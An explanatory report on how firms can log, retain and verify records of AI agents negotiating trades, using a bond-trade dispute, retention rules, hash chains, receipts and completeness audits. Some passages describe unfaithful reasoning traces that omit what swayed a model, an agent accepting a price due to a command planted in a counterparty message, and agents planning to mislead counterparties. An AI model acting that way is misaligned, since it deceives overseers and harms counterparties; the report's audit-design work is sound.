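Surapani and colleagues also want logs to show how a firm's own controls handled each action, including the rule applied and whether the software allowed the action. Suppose the adviser's agent tried to bid 99, above the manager's limit, and the software blocked it. The dealer would never receive that bid and the final terms would look fine, but a supervisor would want to know about the attempt.

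### Why rerunning the model doesn't replace a log

A firm might hope to save only the prompt and the model version and regenerate the rest if anyone asks. In securities law, the dealer's rule allows something similar in one case. A firm may produce its reports on unusual activity in customer accounts on request instead of keeping them for eighteen months. If its computer system has since changed, the firm must explain the changes or, if it can't reproduce the report at all, provide the parameters it used.

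That works because such a report is a fixed calculation on data the firm still has. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different offer. Turning the randomness off doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in batches whose size depended on traffic, which changed the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. After they rewrote the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

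A firm that runs its own model could make the same change, but it would still need every input, including the tool results and the other side's messages, so it would have to save most of the log anyway. It also can't rerun the dealer's agent. In a negotiation of 96 messages, one different word in message 5 could change everything after it. If the adviser rents its model, the provider may also have retired that version.

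Rerunning the agent is useful for testing. The adviser could restart it from message 57 a hundred times, with the saved inputs, and count how often it overlooks "in size". That would help the adviser decide whether to fix the agent, but it wouldn't establish what the agent did on the day of the trade.

### The cost of storage

To illustrate with round numbers, a large dealer's agents might conduct 50,000 negotiations a day, with 200 messages each and 2 kilobytes per message. That is 10 million messages and 20 gigabytes a day, or 5 terabytes in a year of 250 trading days. If the internal traces take up 20 times as much space, they add 100 terabytes a year.

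At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, a dealer that kept everything for six years would eventually pay about $9,000 a year to store the messages and $180,000 a year to store the traces. A full backup would double both costs. Storing the traces is a significant expense, but a firm that makes 12.5 million deals a year can afford it.

The securities industry reports much higher costs. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a letter sent to the SEC in May, gives annual storage costs of $80,000 to about $37 million for broker-dealers and about $500,000 to more than $10 million for advisers. The figures come from what SIFMA calls "small informal surveys" of firms. SIFMA doesn't say how many firms answered, and it is lobbying for narrower rules, so the figures are best read as examples from firms that wanted to support that case.

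One of SIFMA's totals is wrong. In its letter, SIFMA reports that large firms kept 28 million communications on one typical weekday and concludes that they may keep over 1 trillion a year. With 250 working days, 28 million a day comes to 7 billion a year, so SIFMA's total is more than 140 times too high. Its figure for smaller firms, over 250 million a year from about 1 million a day, is about right.

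Seven billion messages of 2 kilobytes would fit in 14 terabytes, so storing plain text can't explain a bill of $37 million. Some of the money probably goes to storing attachments and to the outside vendors that capture and index each channel. Firms told SIFMA they used from 3 to more than 50 such vendors. An agent whose messages all pass through one gateway should be cheaper to record than an employee who uses email, texts, chat and video calls.

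SIFMA makes a better point about firms keeping records they don't need. In its survey, 44 percent of firms had not permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep, even where they had a policy for destroying documents. Firms often consider deletion riskier than storage. When a regulator or a court asks for documents, someone has to search everything the firm has kept, and adding 100 terabytes of traces a year would make that search harder.

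SIFMA proposed limiting which internal messages firms must keep, including by excluding "bot-generated content". Firms estimated that these limits would exempt 10 to 45 percent of their communications. The estimate combines several kinds of message, including one-to-one messages between colleagues, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction would come from excluding agents' messages.

### The dispute over reasoning traces

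The best-known recommendation to log traces comes from a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report, on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), advises developers to record an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces. The traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved affected its decisions. The advice isn't binding, and not all developers go that far. Google's approach, which the report cites as an example, includes intermediate reasoning steps only "where feasible".

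The argument for keeping traces is that they come closer than anything else to explaining why an agent acted as it did. The messages show that the adviser's agent accepted 98.40 with a right to adjust. Its trace might show that it read "in size" as a minimum and thought message 83 had removed that minimum, or that it never considered the words. A supervisor would respond differently to each. A trace can also reveal a plan to mislead the counterparty before any single message looks dishonest.

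Trade secrets are a strong reason for caution. The dealer's traces might include its inventory, its lowest acceptable price and how it values each customer. Anyone who stole a year of these traces could bargain against the dealer knowing most of its strategy. Bengio and colleagues note that logs become targets for attackers and need separate protection.

Traces can also contain personal data. An agent that looks up client accounts may repeat names and balances in free text while it works out how many bonds to buy, and software has trouble finding and removing them there.

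Doubts about a trace's accuracy are more serious, because they affect whether it is worth keeping at all. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one answer. When a hint led the model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. In the bond trade, an agent could likewise accept a price because of a command planted in the dealer's message and list only legitimate-sounding reasons in its trace.

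Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), found much lower rates with ordinary questions that had no planted hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another, then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The two studies measured different things, since Chen and colleagues looked only at cases where a hint had changed the answer. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may do better or worse.

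These results make traces weak evidence of what an agent overlooked. If the adviser's trace mentions a $20 million minimum, the agent very probably considered that reading of message 58, but it may have acted on that reading even if the trace doesn't mention it. An investigator should treat a trace as a lead and check it against the instructions and tool results, which show what information the agent had.

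Some firms can't keep the full trace, because the company whose model they rent gives them only a summary written by another model. These firms can store the summary, but they should label it as a summary.

Surapani and colleagues mention selective capture as a compromise, with full detail for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But the firm has to choose before it knows which deal will go wrong, and the bond trade looked routine until three o'clock. It seems better to keep every trace for some months, and to keep traces longer if the deal led to a complaint, a correction or a blocked action. This rule would have preserved the traces from the bond trade, because the argument began the same afternoon. If nobody noticed a dispute for three years, though, the traces would already have been deleted.

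### How long the rules require

Retention periods differ by a factor of more than ten, and they start at different times.

| Rule | Material | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4, for the dealer | Messages, approvals, written agreements | At least three years |
| SEC Rule 204-2, for the adviser | Messages about orders, order memoranda, written agreements | At least five years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry |
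| MiFID II, for EU investment firms | Recorded calls and electronic communications about trades | Five years, or up to seven if the authority asks |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least six months |
| GDPR, for personal data | Anything about an identifiable person | No longer than the purpose requires |

The dealer also has to keep some basic records for six years, including its daily list of purchases and sales. It must keep its messages easily accessible for the first two years and can move them to slower storage after that.

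The adviser's period is longer than it looks because it starts at the end of the fiscal year. Under the eCFR text, an adviser whose fiscal year is the calendar year must keep a message from January 2026 until the end of 2031, almost six years. This may be why SIFMA describes the period as six years "in practice". SIFMA's letter also promotes cutting it to three years, which advisers said could save them up to 50 percent a year.

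MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires firms to keep recorded calls and electronic communications for five years. The period runs from the creation of each record, according to *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016) by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. If the national authority asks within that time, the firm must keep the material until the authority no longer needs it, but never beyond seven years. Without such a request, the firm may delete the material after five years. A separate UK rule, *Obligation to maintain records*, requires firms to keep data on orders and transactions for five years.

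The AI Act requires both providers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*) and deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*) to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, with a minimum of six months. Six months would be hard to defend for an agent that negotiates year-long employment contracts. Neither article covers the bond trade.

### Limits on keeping personal data

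All of these rules set a minimum retention period except the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which limits how long personal data can be kept but doesn't set a fixed period. A firm has to decide why it needs data about a person, keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that reason lasts, and be able to defend its choice. The bond trade's files would contain the portfolio manager's name and login, and perhaps the cash balances of individual clients.

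An EU firm can normally refuse a trader's request to erase the messages during the five years that MiFID II requires it to keep them. A US recordkeeping duty does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, which recognizes only duties under EU or member state law. An adviser subject to both the SEC's rule and the GDPR would therefore need another ground for keeping the messages, such as a legitimate interest in complying with US law.

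Keeping traces is harder to justify. No law expressly requires an EU firm to keep them for a bond trade. Investigating errors is a specific purpose, unlike possible future usefulness, but it justifies keeping traces for months more easily than for seven years. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise.

Firms can reduce the conflict by storing people's identities separately from the rest of the log. The SEC's rule lets an adviser use codes in place of clients' names. The adviser could store "client 4471 withdrew $6 million" in the tool results and keep the list of names elsewhere, with tighter access. The coded entries remain personal data under the GDPR as long as anyone can link them to a person, but a thief who got only the log would learn much less.

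In InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026), the head of a compliance-software company argues that advisers should consider holding data well past five years because more history would improve their AI systems. The head of Archive Intel, which stores advisers' messages, guesses that over 90 percent of firms still delete data after five years. Both men sell products for handling such data. The 90 percent guess is hard to reconcile with SIFMA's 44 percent, though SIFMA asked about messages that firms didn't have to keep.

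Reusing negotiation records this way raises a problem that reusing a firm's own client notes doesn't, because the adviser could train its agent on thousands of the dealer's past offers to learn when the dealer usually gives in. The SEC's retention rules don't address this, so a dealer that objects would have to forbid it in the trading agreement. If the offers contain personal data, the GDPR would also require the adviser to show that training is compatible with the purpose it collected the data for.

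### A dispute in month 40

Suppose the agents made the bond trade on March 16, 2026, and the adviser paid 98.65 for the smaller amount to get the trade done. In July 2029, 40 months later, a new compliance officer at the adviser comes across the right to adjust the quantity and asks the dealer for the $35,000 back.

The dealer's three-year retention period ended in March 2029. If nobody had asked it to preserve the material, it may have lawfully deleted all 96 messages, the final terms and any approval by its traders. Its daily list of sales still shows $14 million at 98.65, but not the reason for the price. The dealer may still have the system prompt with the rule about $20 million blocks if it continued to use that version.

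The adviser must keep its messages about the order until the end of 2031, so it still has message 58, the dealer's best evidence. The dealer kept no copy, which saved it a few dollars in storage, and now depends on its opponent's files. Those files also have gaps, because the adviser had no clear duty to keep the summary its manager approved and probably no duty to keep its agent's traces.

If both firms had been in the EU, both would still have their messages. If the SEC cut the adviser's period to three years, both copies could be gone, and the firms would have to rely on whatever records either had chosen to keep. New York law generally gives a party six years to sue for breach of contract, so a dispute this late is quite possible.

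The internal layers may disappear much sooner if a firm rents its agent. The SEC's rule requires an adviser to arrange for its records to be preserved before it goes out of business, but puts no such duty on the software company that ran its agent. Bengio and colleagues say that how to preserve audit evidence when an agent is retired still needs study. The adviser can avoid the problem by copying the tool results, settings and traces into its own archive as each negotiation ends.

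Bengio and colleagues make the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that directs several agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organizations. Two firms whose agents negotiate directly have no such operator, so nobody coordinates their retention schedules. They could agree to keep the messages and final terms for six years, which would cover the New York deadline and the adviser's legal retention period. For the dealer in the storage example, the extra three years would add 15 terabytes and cost about $4,500 a year before backups.

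## How can anyone tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

By July 2029 the dealer has deleted its messages and depends on the adviser's copy of message 58. The adviser's claim to the $35,000 would look stronger if that copy lacked the words "in size", which an administrator could remove from an ordinary database in seconds.

Cryptography can reveal whether a log has been altered, using methods that are decades old and need few resources. Showing that a log is complete is much harder, because a message that nobody logged leaves no entry to check.

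### A hash chain of three messages

Suppose the adviser's log contains three entries: its own bid in message 57 and the dealer's messages 58 and 83. The logging software computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the entry changes. With SHA-256, the usual method, a hash is 64 characters long however long the entry is. Nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash.

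In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry n is

h(n) = H(message n, h(n − 1))

The first entry has no predecessor, so that field stays empty. With invented hashes, cut to four characters, the log looks like this:

| Entry | Message | Previous hash, stored in the entry | Hash of the whole entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57: "Bid 98.25 for 20 million" | None | 4c1a |
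| 2 | 58: "We can do 98.40 in size" | 4c1a | 9e07 |
| 3 | 83: quantity adjustable until four | 9e07 | b352 |

If the adviser removes "in size" from entry 2, the hash of that entry changes from 9e07 to, say, 71d8. Entry 3 still contains 9e07, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also creates a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 4c1a, but would still contain 9e07.

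Removing entries from the end of a log leaves no trace in that log. The dealer keeps the same three entries in its own log and would be better off without message 83. If it removes entry 3, the first two entries still fit together, and neither shows that a third existed.

The adviser could also hide its edit by rebuilding the chain. It would replace 9e07 with 71d8 in entry 3 and recompute the last hash, and the altered log would pass every check. A chain that only one firm holds therefore protects against accidents and against employees with limited access, but hardly at all against the firm itself. To protect against the firm, someone outside it has to hold evidence that the firm can't change.

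*NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta, who used them to time-stamp documents. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that identify websites, now uses a related method across the internet.

### Signatures and receipts

A digital signature is a code that a signer computes from a message with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. If the dealer's agent signs message 58 before sending it, the adviser can't remove "in size" without invalidating the signature, and it can't create a new one. This would protect the dealer in 2029 even though the dealer has kept only its public key. The adviser could still say it had lost the message. A firm's signature on its own log adds less, because the firm can sign an altered version as easily as the true one.

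Security engineers call this goal nonrepudiation. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines it for agents as requiring a log entry for every action of a chosen kind. Each entry must tie together who acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence, so that nobody can later deny or change any of these unnoticed. This definition is demanding because even a signed chain fails it if a message is missing.

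A sender needs a signed receipt to stop the other side from denying that a message arrived. Companies have used these receipts for more than twenty years in electronic data interchange, through an internet standard called AS2. Suppose the carmaker sends its supplier an order for 200,000 brake parts. The carmaker's software signs the order and requests a receipt. The supplier's software checks the signature, computes the hash of what it received, and returns that hash in a signed notice. The carmaker's software compares the hash with its own and files the notice with the order. If the supplier later claims that the order never came, or that it was for 20,000 parts, the carmaker can produce the supplier's signed receipt.

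In the bond trade, the adviser's system would sign a receipt listing the number and hash of message 58. The receipt is small and contains no trading secrets, so the dealer could keep it for six years even if it deleted the messages after three. In 2029 the dealer could hash whatever copy the adviser produced and compare the result with the receipt.

The receipt would show only that the adviser's system received the words, not that anyone understood or accepted them. If the adviser's system failed to send a receipt, the dealer's agent would detect that within seconds and could stop bargaining until one arrived.

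*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes receipts for a firm that rents its agent from an operator and has to rely on the operator's log, which a faulty agent or a dishonest operator could falsify. Each outside service that the agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the firm can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The firm can then check the operator's log against the receipts. This doesn't work if the service colludes with the operator, and Figuera concedes that services have no reason to issue receipts today. Two firms that trade with each other do have a reason, since each wants the other's receipts.

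### Lodging the last hash with someone else

The last hash in the chain, b352, depends on every entry before it. If the adviser gives this hash to a third party when the negotiation ends, any later edit, deletion or cut can be detected, because the altered log's last hash won't match the third party's copy. Engineers call this anchoring. The third party could be a time-stamping service, which signs the hash together with the time, or a public log or blockchain that many people copy. It receives only the hash, not the bond or the price.

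*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator of an append-only log if the operator also runs the system that protects it. Lodging a hash of the log with an outside party reduces that need for trust, but only for entries the firm has already covered this way. If a firm alters its log at noon and lodges the hash at one o'clock, the hash will match the altered version.

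The counterparty can also act as the third party for free. The adviser and the dealer could swap their last hashes when they confirm the final terms. Keeping the shared messages in a separate chain would help, because if the adviser mixed in private entries such as client balances, the dealer couldn't recompute the hash without seeing those entries.

### Recent designs and how they performed

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests which of these layers reveals which kind of tampering. Its software records each agent action in eight parts, including the action the model proposed, any human approval and the result. It leaves out reasoning traces, partly because model companies may forbid customers to log them.

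The entries form a hash chain. After every 100 entries, the software also hashes their fingerprints together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the remaining hash is its root. The software then links each root to the previous batch:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t − 1))

Here M(t) is the root of batch t, and R(t) is the value that goes to a public blockchain. The tree lets a firm prove that one entry belongs to a batch without revealing the others. For a batch of 100 entries, the firm hands over that entry and seven hashes.

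Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and swapped entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. They also created forks, which are second versions of the log that a firm might show to someone else.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
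| Second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90 percent means nine positions out of ten, and the one miss was the last entry in the log. Testing all 10,000 positions would have given a rate of 99.99 percent, but someone who wanted to hide a message wouldn't choose a position at random. The tree closed this gap because the software had already fixed the hashes of the finished batch. A firm that controls the whole system could rebuild the tree too, so only the anchor offers real protection against the firm itself.

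All of this took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per entry, compared with 20 millionths and 272 bytes for a plain log. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, or about a fifth of a cent per anchor. The large dealer with 10 million messages a day could anchor one hash a minute on the cheaper network for around $3.30 a day.

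Most firms wouldn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one mainly for parties that have not agreed on a neutral third party in advance. Two agents that have just found each other would be in that position, but the adviser and the dealer can name a time-stamping service in their trading agreement, which may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a broader system. Each organization issues signed identities to its agents, and software at the receiving end checks who is calling and what the caller may do. In a simulation, the checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 40 to 80 percent across the 11 kinds of attack tested in every configuration. The log records who acted, and with which model and tool, in a signed hash chain, but it doesn't stop attacks.

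In a short test of the log, the verification step found every altered field and forged signature. It didn't detect the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. The checks for one request took about 174 microseconds, including about 24 to write the log entry. The simulated organizations all wrote to one shared log, so the test provides little evidence about how to reconcile two separate logs.

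*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a signed hash chain, with the signing key inside a protected kernel, a core part of the system that the agent can't alter. The researchers had used a blockchain in an earlier design but dropped it because of the fees, the delays and the need for every participant to share a ledger. But the counterparty has to trust that the kernel is intact, even though it may run on a computer that the other firm controls. The paper leaves performance tests and detailed proofs to later work, so there are no results to compare with the other two designs.

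Firms could check each other's logs more easily if they all used the same format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a voluntary one. It defines exactly how software must write an entry before hashing it, since a single extra space would change the hash. Signatures are optional. The August 2026 revision recommends that a component other than the agent write the log in more trusted deployments. It also recommends a closing entry that gives the number of entries in the session. This would reveal whether entries had been deleted from the end, unless whoever deleted them also wrote a new closing entry.

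The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores their hashes instead, so the dealer in the bond trade would have to keep the words of message 58 somewhere else. The format also allows a firm to erase an entry, for example to comply with the GDPR, and replace it with a marker that contains the old hash. Software then accepts the break in the chain. An auditor should ask to see the request that led to each marker, because a firm could use one to remove an embarrassing message.

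### What the SEC's storage rule requires

The dealer also has to follow Rule 17a-4(f), the part of the SEC's recordkeeping rule that covers electronic storage. The SEC adopted it in 1997, when firms stored records on optical disks. It required WORM ("write once, read many") storage, which nobody could overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) added an alternative that took effect in January 2023.

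A firm may now use a system that allows changes, if the system keeps an audit trail from which the firm can recreate the original record. The trail must cover:

- every change to the record and every deletion
- the date and time of each action that created, changed or deleted it
- the person who did it, where there was one
- anything else the firm needs to authenticate the record and recreate the original.

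The SEC's first version required the name of an individual, but a commenter pointed out that an automated process often makes the change. Because of the words "where there was one," if the dealer's agent corrected an entry, the audit trail would need the time and the change but not a person's name. A careful dealer would record the agent's version and login anyway.

Firms had complained that they ran WORM systems only to satisfy the rule, while their staff used other, more convenient ones. The SEC accepted much of this. Its examiners usually asked for records from the everyday systems, and turned to the WORM copy when they suspected that someone had altered a record. Trade groups wanted a looser standard that required only appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because an examiner can test whether a system produces the original record, whereas "appropriate" controls guarantee no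 particular result.

This is a sensible test. A hash chain can show that message 58 has changed, but it can't restore the original words, which both of the SEC's options preserve. However, the rule doesn't require the dealer to file a hash with anyone, so an outsider has to trust the dealer's system and the people who run it.

The system must also verify automatically that it stores records completely and accurately. This check applies when a message enters the archive, so it wouldn't detect a message that the gateway never sent to the archive.

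The adviser, which holds the only copy in 2029, is subject to a looser rule. Rule 204-2 requires procedures that reasonably safeguard electronic records from loss, alteration or destruction, but it doesn't require WORM storage or an audit trail.

| Protection | Edit to message 58 | Deletion of message 58 | Message 83 cut off the end | Message never logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that only the firm holds | Visible, unless the firm rebuilds the chain | Visible, unless the firm rebuilds the chain | Not visible | Not visible |
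| Sender's signature on each message | Visible | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Signed receipt that the sender keeps | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible, if the recipient's system sent a receipt |
| Last hash lodged with a third party | Visible | Visible | Visible, if the firm lodged the hash after message 83 | Not visible |
| WORM storage | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Not visible |
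| Audit trail under Rule 17a-4(f) | Original recoverable | Original recoverable | Original recoverable | Not visible |

A firm can combine these methods cheaply. For messages between agents, write-once (WORM) storage and exchanging the last hash of each log would cover most rows of the table, with signed receipts for offers and acceptances.

### Where a perfect chain is no help

A hash chain protects an entry only after the software has written it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the software writes a false log. The study looked at harnesses, the programs that run a model, carry out its tool calls and write the log. In 14 runs, the researchers made a coding harness leave the model's reply out of its log, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

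Logs can also have gaps even when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, Dai and colleagues found missing replies in 19, mostly from this cause or a similar one, though each log looked complete and orderly.

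*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log alone can't show whether it is complete. In one possible history, an agent sends messages a and b, both with a manager's approval, and logs both. In another, it also sends message c without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both histories. A verdict that every message had approval would be wrong about the second history, and a verdict that some message lacked approval would be wrong about the first. The only sound verdict is that the log can't settle the question. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because they would also be identical in both histories.

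The proof holds only if the firm can leave out a message without affecting anyone else's records. If the list of approvals is complete, one unapproved message in a reliable outside record disproves the firm's claim that every message was approved. Confirming the claim is harder because it requires evidence about every message.

Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a thief with an organization's logging key could write a different history that passes every check. Anchors made before the theft would still protect the entries they cover, but nobody could rely on later entries. The dealer might also try to disown message 58 by claiming that someone had stolen its key. Because a thief could backdate a false message to before the theft, Figuera would judge a receipt by when it entered the public log, not by the time written on it.

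A valid signature also doesn't make a statement true. If the dealer's agent wrote that another buyer had offered 98.45, its signature would prove that it made the claim, but not that the buyer existed. If the adviser's pricing tool returned the previous day's quotes, the chain would preserve the wrong prices. Innocent-looking text can also carry a hidden meaning that none of these checks would reveal.

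Even if neither party has falsified its log, the recorded times may conflict. Suppose the dealer's agent had withdrawn its offer at 11:15:03 by the dealer's clock, and the adviser's agent had accepted it at 11:15:02 by the adviser's clock. If the clocks were two seconds apart, the times alone wouldn't show which message came first. Sharif suggests synchronizing the clocks and getting timestamps from an outside party. But a timestamp proves only that a message existed by a certain time, and the sender may have written it earlier.

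Hashes can help more here than clocks. If each message contained the hash of the last message its sender had received, the acceptance would show whether the adviser's agent had already received the withdrawal. The trading agreement would still have to specify what happens when two messages cross in transit.

### Looking for missing messages

An audit for completeness has to start from evidence outside the log. Financial auditors do this when they take a confirmation from a bank or a customer and look for the matching entry in the company's books. Zhao applies the method to agents and recommends first specifying the claim to be checked, including the policy, the period, the records that would settle it and who writes each one. For example, "The archive contains every message that our agents exchanged with dealers in March 2026" is specific enough to check, while "We log everything" is too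 vague.

The auditor can then compare the log with several outside sources:

| Outside source | What a mismatch might mean | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The counterparty's numbered messages | One firm lost, deleted or invented a message | Messages that both firms left out |
| Network traffic | The agent used an address that the archive doesn't cover | The content, if the traffic is encrypted |
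| Executed deals | A deal has no negotiation on file | Negotiations that ended without a deal |
| The model company's copies of requests and replies | The firm's log omits or adds something | Actions that didn't involve the model |

Matching logs with the counterparty requires messages numbered in order. A2A's message identifiers don't show whether a message is missing, so each agent would have to number its own messages from 1. If the dealer's messages run from 1 to 48 and the adviser's archive lacks number 29, the gap is obvious. An archive that stops at 47 shows no gap, so the agents should also exchange a signed total when they finish.

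Each log has to be checked against the other. If the dealer's log contains a message that the adviser's lacks, the adviser may have deleted it, the dealer may have invented it, or A2A may never have delivered it. A signed receipt would usually distinguish these cases.

Network records cover more than the counterparty's log because they include contacts with strangers. If the gateway's records show that the adviser's agent was connected to the dealer's chat page for ten minutes, and the archive has nothing from that time, someone should find out why. Ideally, a team that doesn't run the agents keeps the gateway's records.

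Executed deals are the easiest to check, because the bank that holds the clients' securities has its own record of each purchase. But the bank's records don't cover negotiations that failed. If the dealer's agent routinely refused to quote prices to a certain group of customers, there would be no deals to compare.

A mismatch between records isn't proof of wrongdoing. In an example from Zhao, an agent's signed log contains three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the logging software may have failed to record it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call the case undecidable until another record shows who sent the email. Firms can avoid some of this uncertainty by giving each agent an account that no person uses.

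Dai and colleagues tested how well a two-way comparison works. They kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded the programs the harness started and the messages it exchanged with the model. They fixed the comparison rules before the main test. The comparison found 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms about invented or changed entries on 84 clean ones. For all 708 model calls in that test, the model company's stored copies matched the second log exactly.

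The comparison was less accurate in an earlier test on different records. It found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had listed beforehand. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless condition that they had listed for only one log format. With exceptions added later, the false alarms fell to one. A firm that tries this should expect to spend time working out which differences are harmless. The tests involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, which are simpler to log than a day of bargaining between two companies.

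Even so, comparing the logs worked far better than reading them. The AI model that best told altered records from clean ones detected 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean records. Another detected 85 percent but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the clean records. A panel of people detected 37 percent. An auditor who reads the adviser's 96 messages and finds nothing odd therefore has little evidence that no message was deleted.

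### How many sessions to check

Software can check every message number and every deal. Other checks, such as comparing the dealer's copy of a negotiation with the archive, take a person's time or the counterparty's help, so an auditor will do them on a random sample. The sample has to come from an outside list, such as the network's record of connections, because a session missing from the log can't turn up in a sample drawn from the log.

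Suppose a share p of all sessions is missing. The chance that one randomly chosen session is in the log is 1 − p, and the chance that all n sessions in a sample are there is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing session is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.5 percent of sessions are missing, p is 0.005. With a sample of 598, the formula gives 1 − 0.995^598, or about 95 percent. Rarer gaps require larger samples:

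| Share of sessions missing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample size hardly depends on the total number of sessions, as long as the sample is a small part of them. For a large dealer with 12.5 million negotiations a year, 598 checks are very few. But the auditor has to choose the sessions individually from the whole year. Checking 598 sessions from a single Tuesday would miss a gateway failure that lasted from Wednesday to Friday.

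If all 598 sessions are in the log, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.5 percent of all sessions are missing. For this dealer, 0.5 percent would still be 62,500 negotiations.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find one deliberate deletion. If one session out of 12.5 million is missing, 598 checks have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of including it. An auditor who suspects tampering should also check every deal that led to a complaint, a cancellation or a late price change, a list that would have included the bond trade from the first afternoon. The auditor should ask the counterparty to each of these deals for its copy before the counterparty's retention period ends.

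## What happens to agents' records in a lawsuit?

Suppose the adviser pays 98.65 for its $14 million of bonds on March 16, 2026, to get the trade done, and later sues the dealer for the difference. In a US court, each side can demand the other's documents before trial, send it written questions and examine its employees under oath. Lawyers call this discovery, and the two sides mostly run it themselves, going to the judge when they disagree. Through discovery, the adviser could see the dealer's system prompt, including its rule about $20 million blocks, and the dealer could see how the adviser's agent interpreted the words "in size".

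A fight over $35,000 would probably never reach a federal court, because those courts usually hear contract cases between parties from different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. Suppose, then, that the March trade was the last of 40 since New Year that went the same way, and that the adviser claims $1.4 million. (Many securities firms would have agreed to arbitration, where discovery is narrower. State courts have their own rules, often modeled on the federal ones.)

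### When the duty to preserve begins

Once a firm reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop destroying material that could be relevant to it. Judges created this duty, and Grimm (2015) explains that Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs penalties for lost electronic files, did not change it. According to Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, the events that trigger the duty include a subpoena, a formal investigation order, and the moment when a firm learns, or should have learned, of a potential claim. No court has set a stricter standard for AI.

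The quarrel on the afternoon of March 16 may not trigger the other party's duty to preserve records, because traders argue about prices every day and rarely sue. A letter from the adviser's lawyer on March 20 demanding $1.4 million certainly would. The adviser's own duty probably begins a little before the letter, when the adviser starts to think seriously about suing.

When agents negotiate, a threat to sue may reach only software. Suppose that in a later negotiation the adviser's agent writes that its principal will take legal action over the March trade, and the dealer's agent replies and keeps bargaining. The dealer would have trouble arguing that it didn't know about the threat. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a firm can receive a message even if no individual is aware of it, and the duty to preserve records also covers claims a firm should have known about. A dealer can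 protect itself cheaply by having its software forward to a person any message that mentions lawyers, claims or breach.

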